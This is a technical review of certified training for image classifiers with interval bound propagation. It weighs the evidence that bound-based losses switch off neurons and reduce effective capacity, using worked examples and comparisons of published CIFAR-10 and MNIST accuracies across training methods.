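# Loss of effective capacity in networks trained with bound-based losses

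## Interval bounds, certified training and the accuracy shortfall

Certified training methods train neural networks so that a program can afterwards prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. They are a response to attacks on image classifiers, in which altering each pixel by an amount too small to notice makes an otherwise accurate network misclassify the picture. Engineers can test an ordinary defence only against the attacks they have, and a stronger attack may get through. A proof covers every change within a stated limit, including changes nobody has tried.

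Networks produced by certified training classify unaltered images less accurately than networks of the same design trained in other ways. Many of their neurons output zero, their weights satisfy unusual restrictions, and simple bounds on their outputs are close to exact. One explanation for all of this is that the training loss leaves part of the network unusable, so that a large network performs like a smaller or more constrained one. Effective capacity here means how much of what an architecture could fit it can still fit under a given training loss, and the field has no agreed measure of it. The rival explanation is that the capacity is still there but the optimiser fails to find good weights.

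### The worst-case loss, from below and from above

A classifier takes an input x and returns one score, called a logit, for each class; the class with the highest logit is its prediction. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy. For logits y and correct class t the cross-entropy is

ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − yₜ)), summed over all classes i other than t.

The cross-entropy loss is small when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by a wide margin. A robust network should keep that margin for every input an attacker could produce. In the standard setting, the attacker may change each input coordinate by at most ε, the perturbation radius, so the possible inputs form a box around the original input x. On images, a radius of 2/255 means two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The worst-case loss is the largest cross-entropy in that box.

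Finding this maximum exactly is NP-hard, so training methods approximate it. Adversarial training runs an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result back into the box, and then trains on the input the attack finds. The loss at that input cannot exceed the maximum over the box, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the maximum. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound, which it computes from limits that the logits cannot cross for any input in the box. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) write in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that adversarially trained networks usually resist attacks well but remain hard to certify, while training on interval bounds makes certification possible but severely reduces standard accuracy.

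### Interval bound propagation on a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of any way to get such limits, and the most successful certified-training methods all use it in some form. It passes a box through the network one layer at a time. For an affine layer Wx + b, IBP maps a box with centre c and radius r to a box with centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of W's entries. The absolute values appear because each coordinate may move in either direction, so the contributions to the radius add up rather than cancel. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it separately to the lower and upper ends of each interval.

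A network with three hidden neurons receives the input (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.1. The neurons' inputs are z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 and z₃ = −x₁ + x₂ − 0.3. All the weights are 1 or −1, so each neuron's interval has radius 0.2.

| Neuron | Centre | Interval before ReLU | Interval after ReLU | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1.0 | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] | active |
| z₂ | 0.1 | [−0.1, 0.3] | [0, 0.3] | unstable |
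| z₃ | −0.5 | [−0.7, −0.3] | [0, 0] | inactive |

The values after the ReLU are h₁, h₂ and h₃. The correct class has logit 2h₁ − h₂, and the only other class has logit h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + 0.3, so the margin is h₁ − 2h₂ − h₃ − 0.3. Its centre is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.4 and its radius is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.5, so its interval is [−0.1, 0.9]. Because the lower end is negative, IBP cannot prove that the prediction is safe.

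The prediction is in fact safe, since the smallest margin in the box is 0.1, at the corner (0.7, 0.3). IBP gives −0.1 because it combines h₁ = 0.8 with h₂ = 0.3. No single input produces both values, because the first requires x₁ = 0.5 and the second requires x₁ = 0.7. Interval bounds give the range of each neuron but ignore the dependencies between neurons. The true margins fill [0.1, 0.8], an interval of radius 0.35. Dividing this radius by the IBP radius gives the propagation tightness, which is 0.7 here.

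The margin bound also depends on whether the logits are subtracted before or after bounding. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, folds the subtraction into the last weight matrix before bounding, as the calculation above does. Bounding the two logits separately would give at least 1.3 for the correct class and at most 1.8 for the other. The resulting margin of −0.5 is much worse because h₁ would take a different value in each bound.

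With two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + exp(−margin)). At the unperturbed input, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. The true worst-case loss is 0.644, and the IBP loss, computed from the margin of −0.1, is 0.744. The adversarial training loss equals the true worst-case loss if the attack reaches the corner (0.7, 0.3), and is lower if the attack is weaker.

A training step can reduce the IBP loss by raising the centre of the margin or by shrinking its radius. Shrinking the radius can be as easy as lowering a bias. If training lowers the bias of z₂ by 0.3, that neuron's interval becomes [−0.4, 0], so its output is zero throughout the box and the lower bound on the margin rises from −0.1 to 0.5. The network is now certified at this input, but it no longer uses the difference x₁ − x₂ there. Most concern about lost capacity comes from changes like this.

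### Active, inactive and unstable neurons

The last column of the table uses the terms active, inactive and unstable. Over one input's box, a neuron is active if its ReLU input is never negative, inactive if it is never positive, and unstable if it takes both signs. An active neuron passes its input through unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero, so both are linear within the box. Only unstable neurons make the function nonlinear there, and the ReLU step of IBP loses information at these neurons.

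These states describe a neuron at a particular input. For example, at the input (0.2, 0.8), the neuron z₃ has the interval [0.1, 0.5], so it is active there. A dead neuron is a stronger case because it outputs zero on all the data.

IBP can report a neuron as unstable when its true range has only one sign, and computing exact counts is infeasible for large networks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified-training methods, estimated the share of unstable neurons by sampling 50 perturbations per input and recording which neurons switched between active and inactive. Sampling can only undercount unstable neurons, but in networks from certified training the count came very close to IBP's upper limit. On the MNIST handwritten digits, IBP training at ε = 0.1 left about a third as many unstable neurons as a strong adversarial method.

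Having few unstable neurons also makes the later proof easier. After training, a complete verifier splits the box problem into cases, typically by fixing unstable neurons as on or off, until it proves robustness, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists published results in which complete verification raises one method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.35% to 63.24%.

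### How large the shortfall is

Each network is described by three accuracies. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images it classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that it classifies the image correctly under every allowed change. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the adversarial accuracy.

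Older comparisons of training methods mixed different schedules, verifiers and tuning budgets. CTBENCH (Mao and colleagues) reimplemented the main methods in one library, corrected batch normalisation faults in earlier code, and retuned every method on the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7. The table gives natural / adversarial / certified accuracy in per cent. EDAC is a refinement of PGD training. CROWN-IBP tightens the final bounds with linear relaxations. The last three methods soften the IBP loss: SABR propagates a smaller box around an attack point, TAPS uses IBP for the early layers and PGD for the rest, and MTL-IBP uses a weighted sum of a PGD loss and an IBP loss.

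| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.47 / 98.97 / ≈0 | 99.43 / 93.83 / ≈0 | 88.67 / 72.41 / ≈0 | 78.71 / 35.93 / ≈0 |
| EDAC | 99.58 / 98.95 / ≈0 | 99.51 / 95.02 / ≈0 | 89.18 / 72.42 / ≈0 | 78.95 / 42.48 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.27 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 94.30 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 |
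| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.23 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 94.29 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.28 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.77 / 32.59 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.47 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 94.46 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 65.56 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 36.11 / 35.34 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.58 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 94.66 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 62.62 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.69 / 35.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.44 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 94.55 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 |

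Standard training, with no robustness term, reaches 99.50% natural accuracy on MNIST and 91.27% on CIFAR-10. Part of the accuracy lost in certified training comes from robustness itself, since PGD training also lowers natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 2.6 points at 2/255 and 12.6 points at 8/255. At 2/255, MTL-IBP is 9.9 points below PGD and plain IBP is 21.2 points below it. At 8/255, these gaps grow to 24.4 and 30.2 points. A theory of lost capacity has to explain the gaps between PGD and the certified methods.

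The ≈0 certified accuracy for PGD and EDAC rests on a small trial, in which the verifier could not prove any of the first ten test images robust within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma ran a larger check on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images and certified 1.2% of them for an adversarially trained CNN7 at 2/255 and none at 8/255. Such figures mostly measure how hard the network is to verify, and many of the unproved images may well be robust. By contrast, plain IBP's adversarial and certified accuracy at 2/255 differ by only 0.11 points, so a better verifier could add almost nothing, and the shortfall lies in the network's own behaviour.

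The shortfall is less consistent in adversarial accuracy than in natural accuracy. At 2/255, MTL-IBP is 4.7 points behind PGD. At 8/255, it is level with PGD but 6.5 points behind EDAC, so comparing it with PGD alone would understate how much robustness certified training loses at the larger radius.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the gap almost closes. MTL-IBP comes within 0.3 points of PGD in natural accuracy, and TAPS certifies 98.52% of images, while PGD training reaches 98.97% accuracy under attack. Mao and colleagues cite this as an example of what happens when a model has sufficient capacity. But an easy dataset also makes optimisation easier, so the result fits the rival explanation equally well.

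### Whether newer work has closed the gap

Papers from 2026 improve on these figures, mainly at the smaller radius. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of four existing methods to find the best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. At 2/255, one of their SABR networks has 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, both higher than for the CTBENCH version. CROWN-IBP rose to 76.33% natural and 60.94% certified accuracy, so poor tuning caused much of its earlier deficit. At 8/255, gains in one kind of accuracy mostly came with losses in the other. SABR reached 56.06% natural accuracy with 34.26% certified.

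Two other papers use an adversarially trained CNN7 as a teacher for a certified one. De Palma trains the certified network to match the teacher's internal features and gets 81.55% natural and 64.60% certified accuracy at 2/255. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train it to match the teacher's output probabilities instead. Their network has a higher certified accuracy, 65.08%, but a lower natural accuracy, 79.21%. They also report 53.69% natural and 35.84% certified accuracy at 8/255, and 99.25% and 98.53% on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

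Small differences among these numbers mean little. Kaulen and colleagues treat gaps of up to half a point as insignificant, because retraining the same configuration with a new random seed can shift results by that much. They also tuned on the test set, as De Palma did and as is common in the field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set, the trade-offs were worse in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. Published certified-training results are therefore probably too high, and the real shortfall may be somewhat larger than the tables suggest, unless the adversarial baselines are equally inflated.

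Even if accepted as reported, the new figures show a clear gap. The teachers and students in these papers share one architecture, yet De Palma's student is 6.7 points below its teacher in natural accuracy at 2/255 and 23.0 points below at 8/255. The same seven layers can therefore represent a classifier with much higher natural accuracy than certified training produces, even when that classifier is the student's teacher.

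At 8/255, SortNet, which replaces ReLU layers with a design that caps how fast the output can change, certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images, about 4.6 points above the best ReLU result here. This is evidence against the data being the limit, and it leads De Palma to suspect that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that radius. At 2/255, however, SortNet certifies 56.94%, about level with plain IBP and CROWN-IBP and well below SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, so its advantage is not general.

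### Four things that "capacity" can mean

Claims that certified training wastes capacity often run together four different quantities. Each can fall while the others stay where they are.

The easiest to measure is neuron utilisation, the share of neurons with non-zero output on an unperturbed input, which is two out of three in the worked example. A fall in utilisation may be harmless, because a wide network may have had more neurons than it needed. If z₃ were dead, meaning that it output zero on every possible input and not only on the data, deleting it would leave the network's function and training accuracy unchanged and place no new limit on the remaining weights.

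A network can keep every neuron active even when its weights are restricted to certain signs or sizes. For example, if all weights are non-negative, all biases are positive and pixel values are zero or more, every neuron is active, but increasing a pixel can never lower a logit. Mao and colleagues point out that non-negative weights make interval bounds exact in linear networks but also make a network much less expressive. Whether the restriction hurts training accuracy depends on the task. If higher pixel values always favour the same class, the restricted network may still fit the data well.

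Capacity can also mean fit to the training set, measured by how many training examples the network classifies correctly, either as they are or under every allowed change. Fit can drop independently of the other quantities, because an optimiser that stops at a poor solution leaves a badly fitted network even if all its neurons are on and its weights are free to take any value. There is some evidence that poor fit does not explain all of the test error. While building CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings frequently overfitted, and they strengthened a penalty on the weights until training and validation performance roughly matched.

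The most abstract meaning concerns which functions a network can represent with exact bounds. The small network above is correct on its whole box, but IBP cannot prove this. Whether other weights could compute the same function with exact interval bounds depends on the function, the kind of architecture and the bounding method, not on training. Replacing intervals with a tighter method can enlarge the set of functions that have exact bounds without changing the weights, neurons or training predictions of an existing network.

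If reactivating inactive neurons does not improve accuracy, that is evidence against a shortage of working neurons as the explanation. The signs of the network's weights could still limit accuracy, or there may be no network that computes the required function and has exact interval bounds.

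## The view that certified training switches off too many neurons

Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), and Lyu, Guo and colleagues, in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021), argued that IBP training reduces a network's capacity by turning off too many neurons. Both groups found that most ReLUs in IBP-trained networks output zero over an image's entire perturbation box. Each group proposed a remedy that keeps more neurons on, and both remedies made the networks more accurate.

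### Why a switched-off neuron tightens the bound

Suppose three neurons have the input intervals [1, 5], [−1, 3] and [−5, −1], each of width 4. The ReLU turns these into [1, 5], [0, 3] and [0, 0], so the widths become 4, 3 and 0. The next layer multiplies each width by the absolute value of the outgoing weight and adds up the products. The third neuron, which is inactive over its whole interval, therefore adds nothing to the width of any later bound, whatever its outgoing weights are.

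As the worked example showed, lowering a bias is enough to make a neuron inactive. The unstable neuron's width after the ReLU equals the upper end of its interval, so lowering the bias reduces the width by the same amount until the neuron is inactive and the width is zero. Raising the bias by 1 would also make the neuron stable, but its interval would then be [0, 4] and its width would grow from 3 to 4. For the active neuron, small changes to the bias shift both ends of the interval equally and leave the width at 4. Smaller incoming weights would also narrow the interval, but an active neuron's width would reach zero only if those weights were all zero.

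The pressure to switch neurons off is easiest to see in the last hidden layer. To bound the margin between the correct class and a rival from below, IBP multiplies each positive weight by the lower end of its neuron's interval and each negative weight by the upper end. After the ReLU, the lower end for an unstable neuron is zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the bound if its weight is positive and reduces the bound if its weight is negative. An unstable neuron in this layer can therefore never raise the certified margin, however informative it is about the unperturbed image. For the same reason, a pure IBP loss never pushes the neuron's bias up on an image where the neuron is unstable. An upward push can only come from other images, on which the neuron is already active, or from an added loss on unperturbed images. Shi and colleagues note that almost all neurons are unstable at the start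 of IBP training, so this pressure acts on nearly the whole network.

Once a neuron is inactive on an image, that image stops training it. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the slope of the ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs. The clean loss depends on the neuron's value at the unperturbed image, and the bound loss depends on the two ends of the neuron's interval. Both ends are negative, and the value at the unperturbed image lies between them, so neither loss produces a gradient for the incoming weights or the bias. The outgoing weights get no gradient either, because their gradients are proportional to the neuron's output or to the ends of its output interval, which are all zero. Lyu and colleagues warn that this may stop the network from learning at some point in training.

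A neuron that is inactive on one training image gets no gradient from that image, but its weights can still change through any other image on which it is active. A neuron that is inactive on every training image is much harder to recover, because its input can rise again only if earlier layers change or batch normalisation shifts it.

### Neuron states with and without batch normalisation

Shi and colleagues counted neuron states in CNN7 networks that they trained on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255 for 160 passes through the training data. They varied the use of batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean over a batch of images from each neuron's input (centring), divides by the standard deviation (scaling), and then applies a learned scale and shift. Centring helps prevent neurons from switching off, because a neuron whose average input is near zero will usually get a positive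 input on some images. Earlier certified-training networks lacked batch normalisation in some or all of their layers.

| Batch normalisation | Active neurons (%) | Inactive neurons (%) | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.37 | 90.57 | 42.64 | 30.09 |
| Centring only | 13.48 | 84.73 | 44.64 | 31.93 |
| Scaling only | 16.94 | 80.40 | 45.59 | 32.22 |
| Both | 21.30 | 75.90 | 48.28 | 34.42 |

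The remaining 2% to 3% of neurons were unstable. Both kinds of accuracy rise with the share of active neurons, which is the most direct evidence for the view.

However, batch normalisation also makes ordinary networks easier to train, which alone could raise accuracy. The result in the scaling row is especially hard to attribute to neuron states. Dividing an input by a positive number cannot change its sign, so scaling does not itself turn any neuron on, yet it raised the active share more than centring did. Shi and colleagues conjecture that scaling eases optimisation, which makes the network less prone to lower its loss by making most neurons inactive. If so, easier optimisation raised both accuracy and the number of active neurons, and the change in neuron states did not cause the gain in accuracy.

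The network in the last row has the same accuracy as Shi and colleagues' complete method, so all four networks apparently used that method's other training changes. Those changes did not help without batch normalisation. A plain IBP network with no batch normalisation reached 42.92% natural and 30.57% certified accuracy, slightly better than the network in the first row.

Certified training usually begins with a warm-up that gradually raises the perturbation radius from zero to the target. Shi and colleagues found that shortening this warm-up also leaves more neurons inactive, probably because the radius reaches its target before the weights have adapted to keep the intervals narrow, and neurons that become inactive at that stage rarely recover. With batch normalisation in every layer, plain IBP reached 41.28% natural and 30.12% certified accuracy with a 20-epoch warm-up, and 46.20% and 32.99%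 with an 80-epoch one. But the network with the longer warm-up also trained for 160 epochs in total, compared with 70 for the other, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to inactive neurons.

### A penalty on unbalanced neuron states

Shi and colleagues also tried to control the neuron states directly. In each hidden layer, let c be the centre of a neuron's interval before the ReLU, and let c̄ be the mean of these centres. Two ratios compare the active neurons with the inactive ones:

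α = (sum of c over active neurons) / (−sum of c over inactive neurons)

β = (sum of (c − c̄)² over active neurons) / (sum of (c − c̄)² over inactive neurons)

For a network with m hidden layers and a tolerance q, the penalty is

(1/(qm)) Σ [max(0, q − min(α, 1/α)) + max(0, q − min(β, 1/β))], summed over the layers.

Shi and colleagues set q to 0.5, so a layer incurs no penalty while both ratios lie between 0.5 and 2. The penalty balances the size of the two groups' contributions, not the number of neurons in each group. For example, a layer with one active neuron centred at 3 and two inactive neurons centred at −1.5 has α = 1 and β = 2, so it incurs no penalty although two thirds of its neurons are off. The penalty also fades during the warm-up and disappears when the radius reaches its target. Training then uses the IBP loss alone and can switch off more neurons without penalty.

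The other two parts of the complete method are an initialisation that keeps interval widths from growing from layer to layer and a tightness penalty that applies when the average width in a layer exceeds twice the width at the input. The table gives natural / certified accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with batch normalisation in every layer.

| Training | 70 epochs, 20 of warm-up | 160 epochs, 80 of warm-up |
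|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 41.28 / 30.12 | 46.20 / 32.99 |
| With initialisation | 41.07 / 30.40 | 45.41 / 32.37 |
| With initialisation and balance penalty | 41.51 / 30.62 | 46.71 / 33.54 |
| With initialisation and tightness penalty | 43.24 / 31.04 | 46.92 / 33.26 |
| With all three | 43.36 / 31.19 | 48.28 / 34.42 |

On the longer schedule, the balance penalty adds about 1.3 points of natural and 1.2 points of certified accuracy, with or without the tightness penalty. On the shorter schedule, it adds at most 0.4 and 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The inactivation view predicts the reverse, because short warm-ups leave the most neurons inactive and a penalty against inactive neurons should help most there. Twenty epochs may have given the balance penalty too little time to work, but the tightness penalty added about two points of natural accuracy in the same number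 of epochs.

Even the gain on the longer schedule is small compared with the shortfall. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues applied batch normalisation, this initialisation and the warm-up penalties to every certified-training method, and the methods still trailed PGD by 24 to 30 points in natural accuracy at 8/255.

### IBP-trained networks under a tighter verifier

Lyu and colleagues call a neuron "dead" when its interval on a single image has no positive part, which is usually called inactive. They trained DM-large, a convolutional network from earlier IBP work, on CIFAR-10 at 2.2/255 and averaged its neuron states over 100 test images at 2/255. Most of its neurons were inactive, whereas more than 95% of the neurons in a normally trained network were unstable.

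They used these counts to explain part of why CROWN, a verification method that normally gives much tighter bounds than IBP, gives very loose bounds on IBP-trained networks, looser than IBP's. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found this in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, which introduced CROWN-IBP training.

CROWN places one straight line above each ReLU and one below it, then combines the lines of all the layers into linear bounds on the output in terms of the input. Because these bounds remain functions of the input, they capture dependencies that IBP loses. Lyu and colleagues proved that IBP is the special case in which all the lines are horizontal. For a neuron whose input z lies in [−1, 3], IBP uses the constants 0 and 3. CROWN's upper line rises from 0 at z = −1 to 3 at z = 3, which is tighter than the constant 3. Its lower line is by default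 either y = 0 or y = z, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. Here that is y = z, which gives −1 at z = −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

On normally trained networks, the sloping lower line usually gives tighter bounds. IBP training, however, adjusts the weights to tighten the bounds only for horizontal lines. Lyu and colleagues therefore fixed the lower line of every unstable neuron at zero and proved that CROWN's bounds are then never looser than IBP's.

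They tested this on an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. CROWN needed too much memory, so they used variants that need less. IBP failed to verify 70.10% of the images. A variant that uses CROWN only for the last layer failed on 85.66% with the default lines and on 70.01% with the tight ones. Linear bound propagation, a variant they developed, verified no images with the default lines, and its average lower bound on the margin was about −246,000, compared with 2.1 for IBP. With the tight lines, it failed on 70.05%. The best combination failed on 69.98%, 0.12 points less than IBP.

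Inactive neurons cannot explain why CROWN with its default lines does worse than IBP on these networks. Both methods use zero for both lines at an inactive neuron, so any damage must come from the unstable neurons. Inactive neurons do help to explain why the tight lines gain only 0.12 points, since CROWN cannot improve on IBP where both already give zero. They do not fully explain it, because CROWN uses the exact line y = z at active neurons and could tighten the bounds further if the contributions of different active neurons partly cancelled. The small gain could mean that few neurons are active, or that the weights of the active ones allow little cancellation.

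A mismatch between training and verification can also arise without IBP. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier experiment with two certification methods, each with its own training procedure. Each method proved fewer than 10% of the images robust when applied to a network trained for the other. Poor results under a different verifier are therefore weak evidence of lost capacity.

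### An activation function that is also flat above zero

Lyu and colleagues' remedy was to replace the ReLU, which can give an output interval of zero width only by outputting zero. Their parameterised ramp function, or ParamRamp, rises like a ReLU up to a point r and is flat from there on. In its simplest form the output is min(max(z, 0), r), and each neuron learns its own r. With r = 1, the input interval [1, 5] gives the output interval [1, 1], which has zero width. A ParamRamp neuron can therefore give a robust low value on some images and a robust high value on others.

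The flat regions still block gradients to the incoming weights, so Lyu and colleagues also tried giving these regions a slight slope, or leak, of 0.01, which they either kept fixed or reduced to zero during training. They ran the same variants of leaky ReLU, which has a leak below zero but no flat region above it. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of restoring gradients from that of the second flat region. The table gives natural / certified accuracy in per cent for DM-large networks trained and verified with IBP on CIFAR-10.

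| Activation | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 60.78 / 44.81 | 41.57 / 29.19 |
| Leaky ReLU, fixed leak | 67.70 / 47.98 | 44.84 / 30.95 |
| Leaky ReLU, decreasing leak | 65.40 / 46.23 | 44.38 / 31.68 |
| ParamRamp, no leak | 63.53 / 46.91 | 43.68 / 31.11 |
| ParamRamp, fixed leak | 66.55 / 51.61 | 45.84 / 31.74 |
| ParamRamp, decreasing leak | 65.83 / 52.16 | 44.72 / 32.74 |

At 2/255, adding only a leak raises natural accuracy by 6.9 points, more than any version of ParamRamp does. Blocked gradients therefore seem to have reduced these networks' accuracy considerably. The second flat region matters more for certified accuracy, where the best ramp network beats the best leaky one by 4.2 points at 2/255 and 1.1 points at 8/255.

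Neither change helps as much with CROWN-IBP training. At 2/255, ParamRamp with a decreasing leak has 71.82% natural and 54.26% certified accuracy, compared with 71.52% and 53.97% for ReLU. At 8/255 it gains about two points on both measures, but a leaky ReLU with a decreasing leak loses 9.9 points of natural accuracy. If blocked gradients limited every certified network, adding a leak should not reduce accuracy that much.

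The ReLU figures are also a weak baseline. Lyu and colleagues copied them from earlier papers, although they also retrained the ReLU networks to test them with their own verifier. Their best network at 8/255, a ParamRamp network trained with CROWN-IBP, has 48.06% natural and 34.81% certified accuracy. Shi and colleagues came close with ordinary ReLUs, at 48.28% and 34.42%, and needed 160 epochs instead of 3,200. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, ParamRamp raised the certified accuracy of IBP training from 85.20% to 89.10%, and Shi and colleagues averaged 88.97% with ReLUs. The comparisons are loose because the architectures differ, but better training of ReLU networks has recovered about as much accuracy as the new activation did.

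Lyu and colleagues found that many neurons in ParamRamp networks are still in the lower flat region and a considerable number are in the upper one. They take this variety as a sign of greater capacity, but the upper region adds capacity only where a neuron is high on some images and low on others. A neuron that is in the upper region on every image outputs a constant, which the next layer's bias could supply. Their remark that ParamRamp networks overfitted in some cases is better evidence of greater capacity, since overfitting suggests a closer fit to the training data.

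### Stable neurons that stay on

Xiao and colleagues had earlier tried to make neurons stable on purpose, to speed up exact verification by leaving the verifier fewer unstable neurons to split into cases. They trained networks adversarially and added a penalty for each neuron, −tanh(1 + lu), where l and u are the ends of its interval before the ReLU. The product lu is positive when both ends have the same sign, which means the neuron is always on or always off. The intervals [1, 5] and [−5, −1] both have lu = 5 and a penalty of almost exactly −1, while [−1, 3] has lu = −3 and a penalty of 0.96. The penalty is therefore the same for the always-on neuron as for the always-off one, but under IBP the first has an interval of width 4 after the ReLU and the second has width 0.

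Xiao and colleagues give an example in which active neurons need not hinder a verifier. An input x between 0 and 1 feeds two neurons, x + 2 and −x + 2, and the next layer adds their outputs. The neurons have the intervals [2, 3] and [1, 2], so IBP puts the sum between 3 and 5. Because both neurons are always active, a verifier can drop the two ReLUs, cancel x and find that the sum is always 4. The advantage of inactive neurons over active ones therefore comes from interval bounds, and verification in general does not require neurons to be inactive.

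The table compares networks trained with and without the stability penalty. It reports the average number of unstable neurons per test image, and the certified accuracy with a verifier time limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Setting | Penalty | Unstable neurons | Natural (%) | Adversarial (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | no | 278.2 | 98.94 | 95.12 | 91.58 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | yes | 101.0 | 98.68 | 95.13 | 94.33 |
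| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | no | 360.0 | 64.64 | 51.58 | 45.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | yes | 234.3 | 61.12 | 49.92 | 45.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | no | 665.9 | 50.69 | 31.28 | 7.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | yes | 54.2 | 40.45 | 26.78 | 20.27 |

On MNIST, the penalty cut the average solving time from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds and lowered natural accuracy by 0.26 points. Certified accuracy rose because the verifier finished more images within the time limit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty removed 92% of the unstable neurons, and natural accuracy fell by 10.2 points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons, and they warn that too heavy a penalty reduces capacity. Their counts do not separate active from inactive stable neurons, so the newly stable neurons may have been mostly inactive. However, the penalty has no built-in preference for inactive neurons, and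 it still came with a large drop in accuracy.

### Neuron use under newer training methods

If inactive neurons limit accuracy, the more accurate certified-training methods should leave more neurons on. Mao and colleagues checked this in CTBENCH by measuring neuron utilisation. Standard training on MNIST gives 42.99% utilisation, so more than half the neurons are off for any one image even without a robustness term in the loss.

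On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP leave fewer neurons active than plain IBP does, yet their natural accuracy is about 0.3 points higher and their certified accuracy is 0.1 to 0.3 points higher. These differences are small because MNIST is easy, but they are the opposite of what the inactivation view predicts.

The pattern changes at ε = 0.3, where TAPS and MTL-IBP keep more neurons on but plain IBP does not. Their natural accuracy is only slightly higher than IBP's, by 0.02 points for TAPS and 0.20 points for MTL-IBP. EDAC, an adversarial method whose loss contains no bounds, has much the same neuron utilisation as TAPS and MTL-IBP, so low utilisation at a small radius is not peculiar to bound-based losses.

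The CIFAR-10 results fit the view better. The adversarial methods keep more neurons on at the large radius, but none of the certified-training methods does. This is also where the accuracy gap between the two groups is widest. Yet MTL-IBP's natural accuracy at 8/255 is 5.8 points higher than IBP's, so methods that share this weakness can still differ a lot in accuracy.

Mao and colleagues suggest that good training methods adaptively keep the neurons that a task needs. But accuracy is the only sign of which neurons those are. Without a separate way to identify them, an accurate network would support the idea whether it had few neurons on or many, because whichever neurons were on would count as the necessary ones.

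Unstable neurons follow a clearer pattern than utilisation. The MNIST count at ε = 0.1, where IBP left about a third as many as EDAC, is one example. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues compared the lower estimate from sampled perturbations with the upper limit from IBP bounds:

| Training | Unstable, sampled (%) | Unstable, IBP limit (%) | Natural accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 67.49 |
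| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 67.60 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 74.44 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 77.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 78.82 |

In all these networks, at least 96% of the neurons behave linearly within the box. The two most accurate networks have the most unstable neurons, which could mean that training requires some of them or only that a weaker bound loss removes fewer. However, TAPS is seven points more accurate than IBP with almost the same sampled share of unstable neurons.

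### What neuron counts can show about capacity

The average number of inactive neurons per image doesn't show whether the same neurons are inactive each time. Suppose each image switches off 90 of the 100 neurons in a layer. If they are always the same 90, the layer has only ten working neurons and has lost most of its capacity. If each image turns on a different set of ten, all 100 neurons are used, and there are about 17 trillion possible sets. Shi and colleagues' network without batch normalisation had 90.57% inactive neurons, which is compatible with either case. Counting the neurons that are off on every training image would distinguish the two cases.

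Comparing certified networks with normally trained ones also makes the change look larger than it is. An unstable neuron may already be off at the unperturbed image, and more than half of all neurons in the standard MNIST network are. When certified training makes such a neuron inactive, its output at the image stays at zero, but perturbations in the box can no longer turn it on, which is part of what robustness requires.

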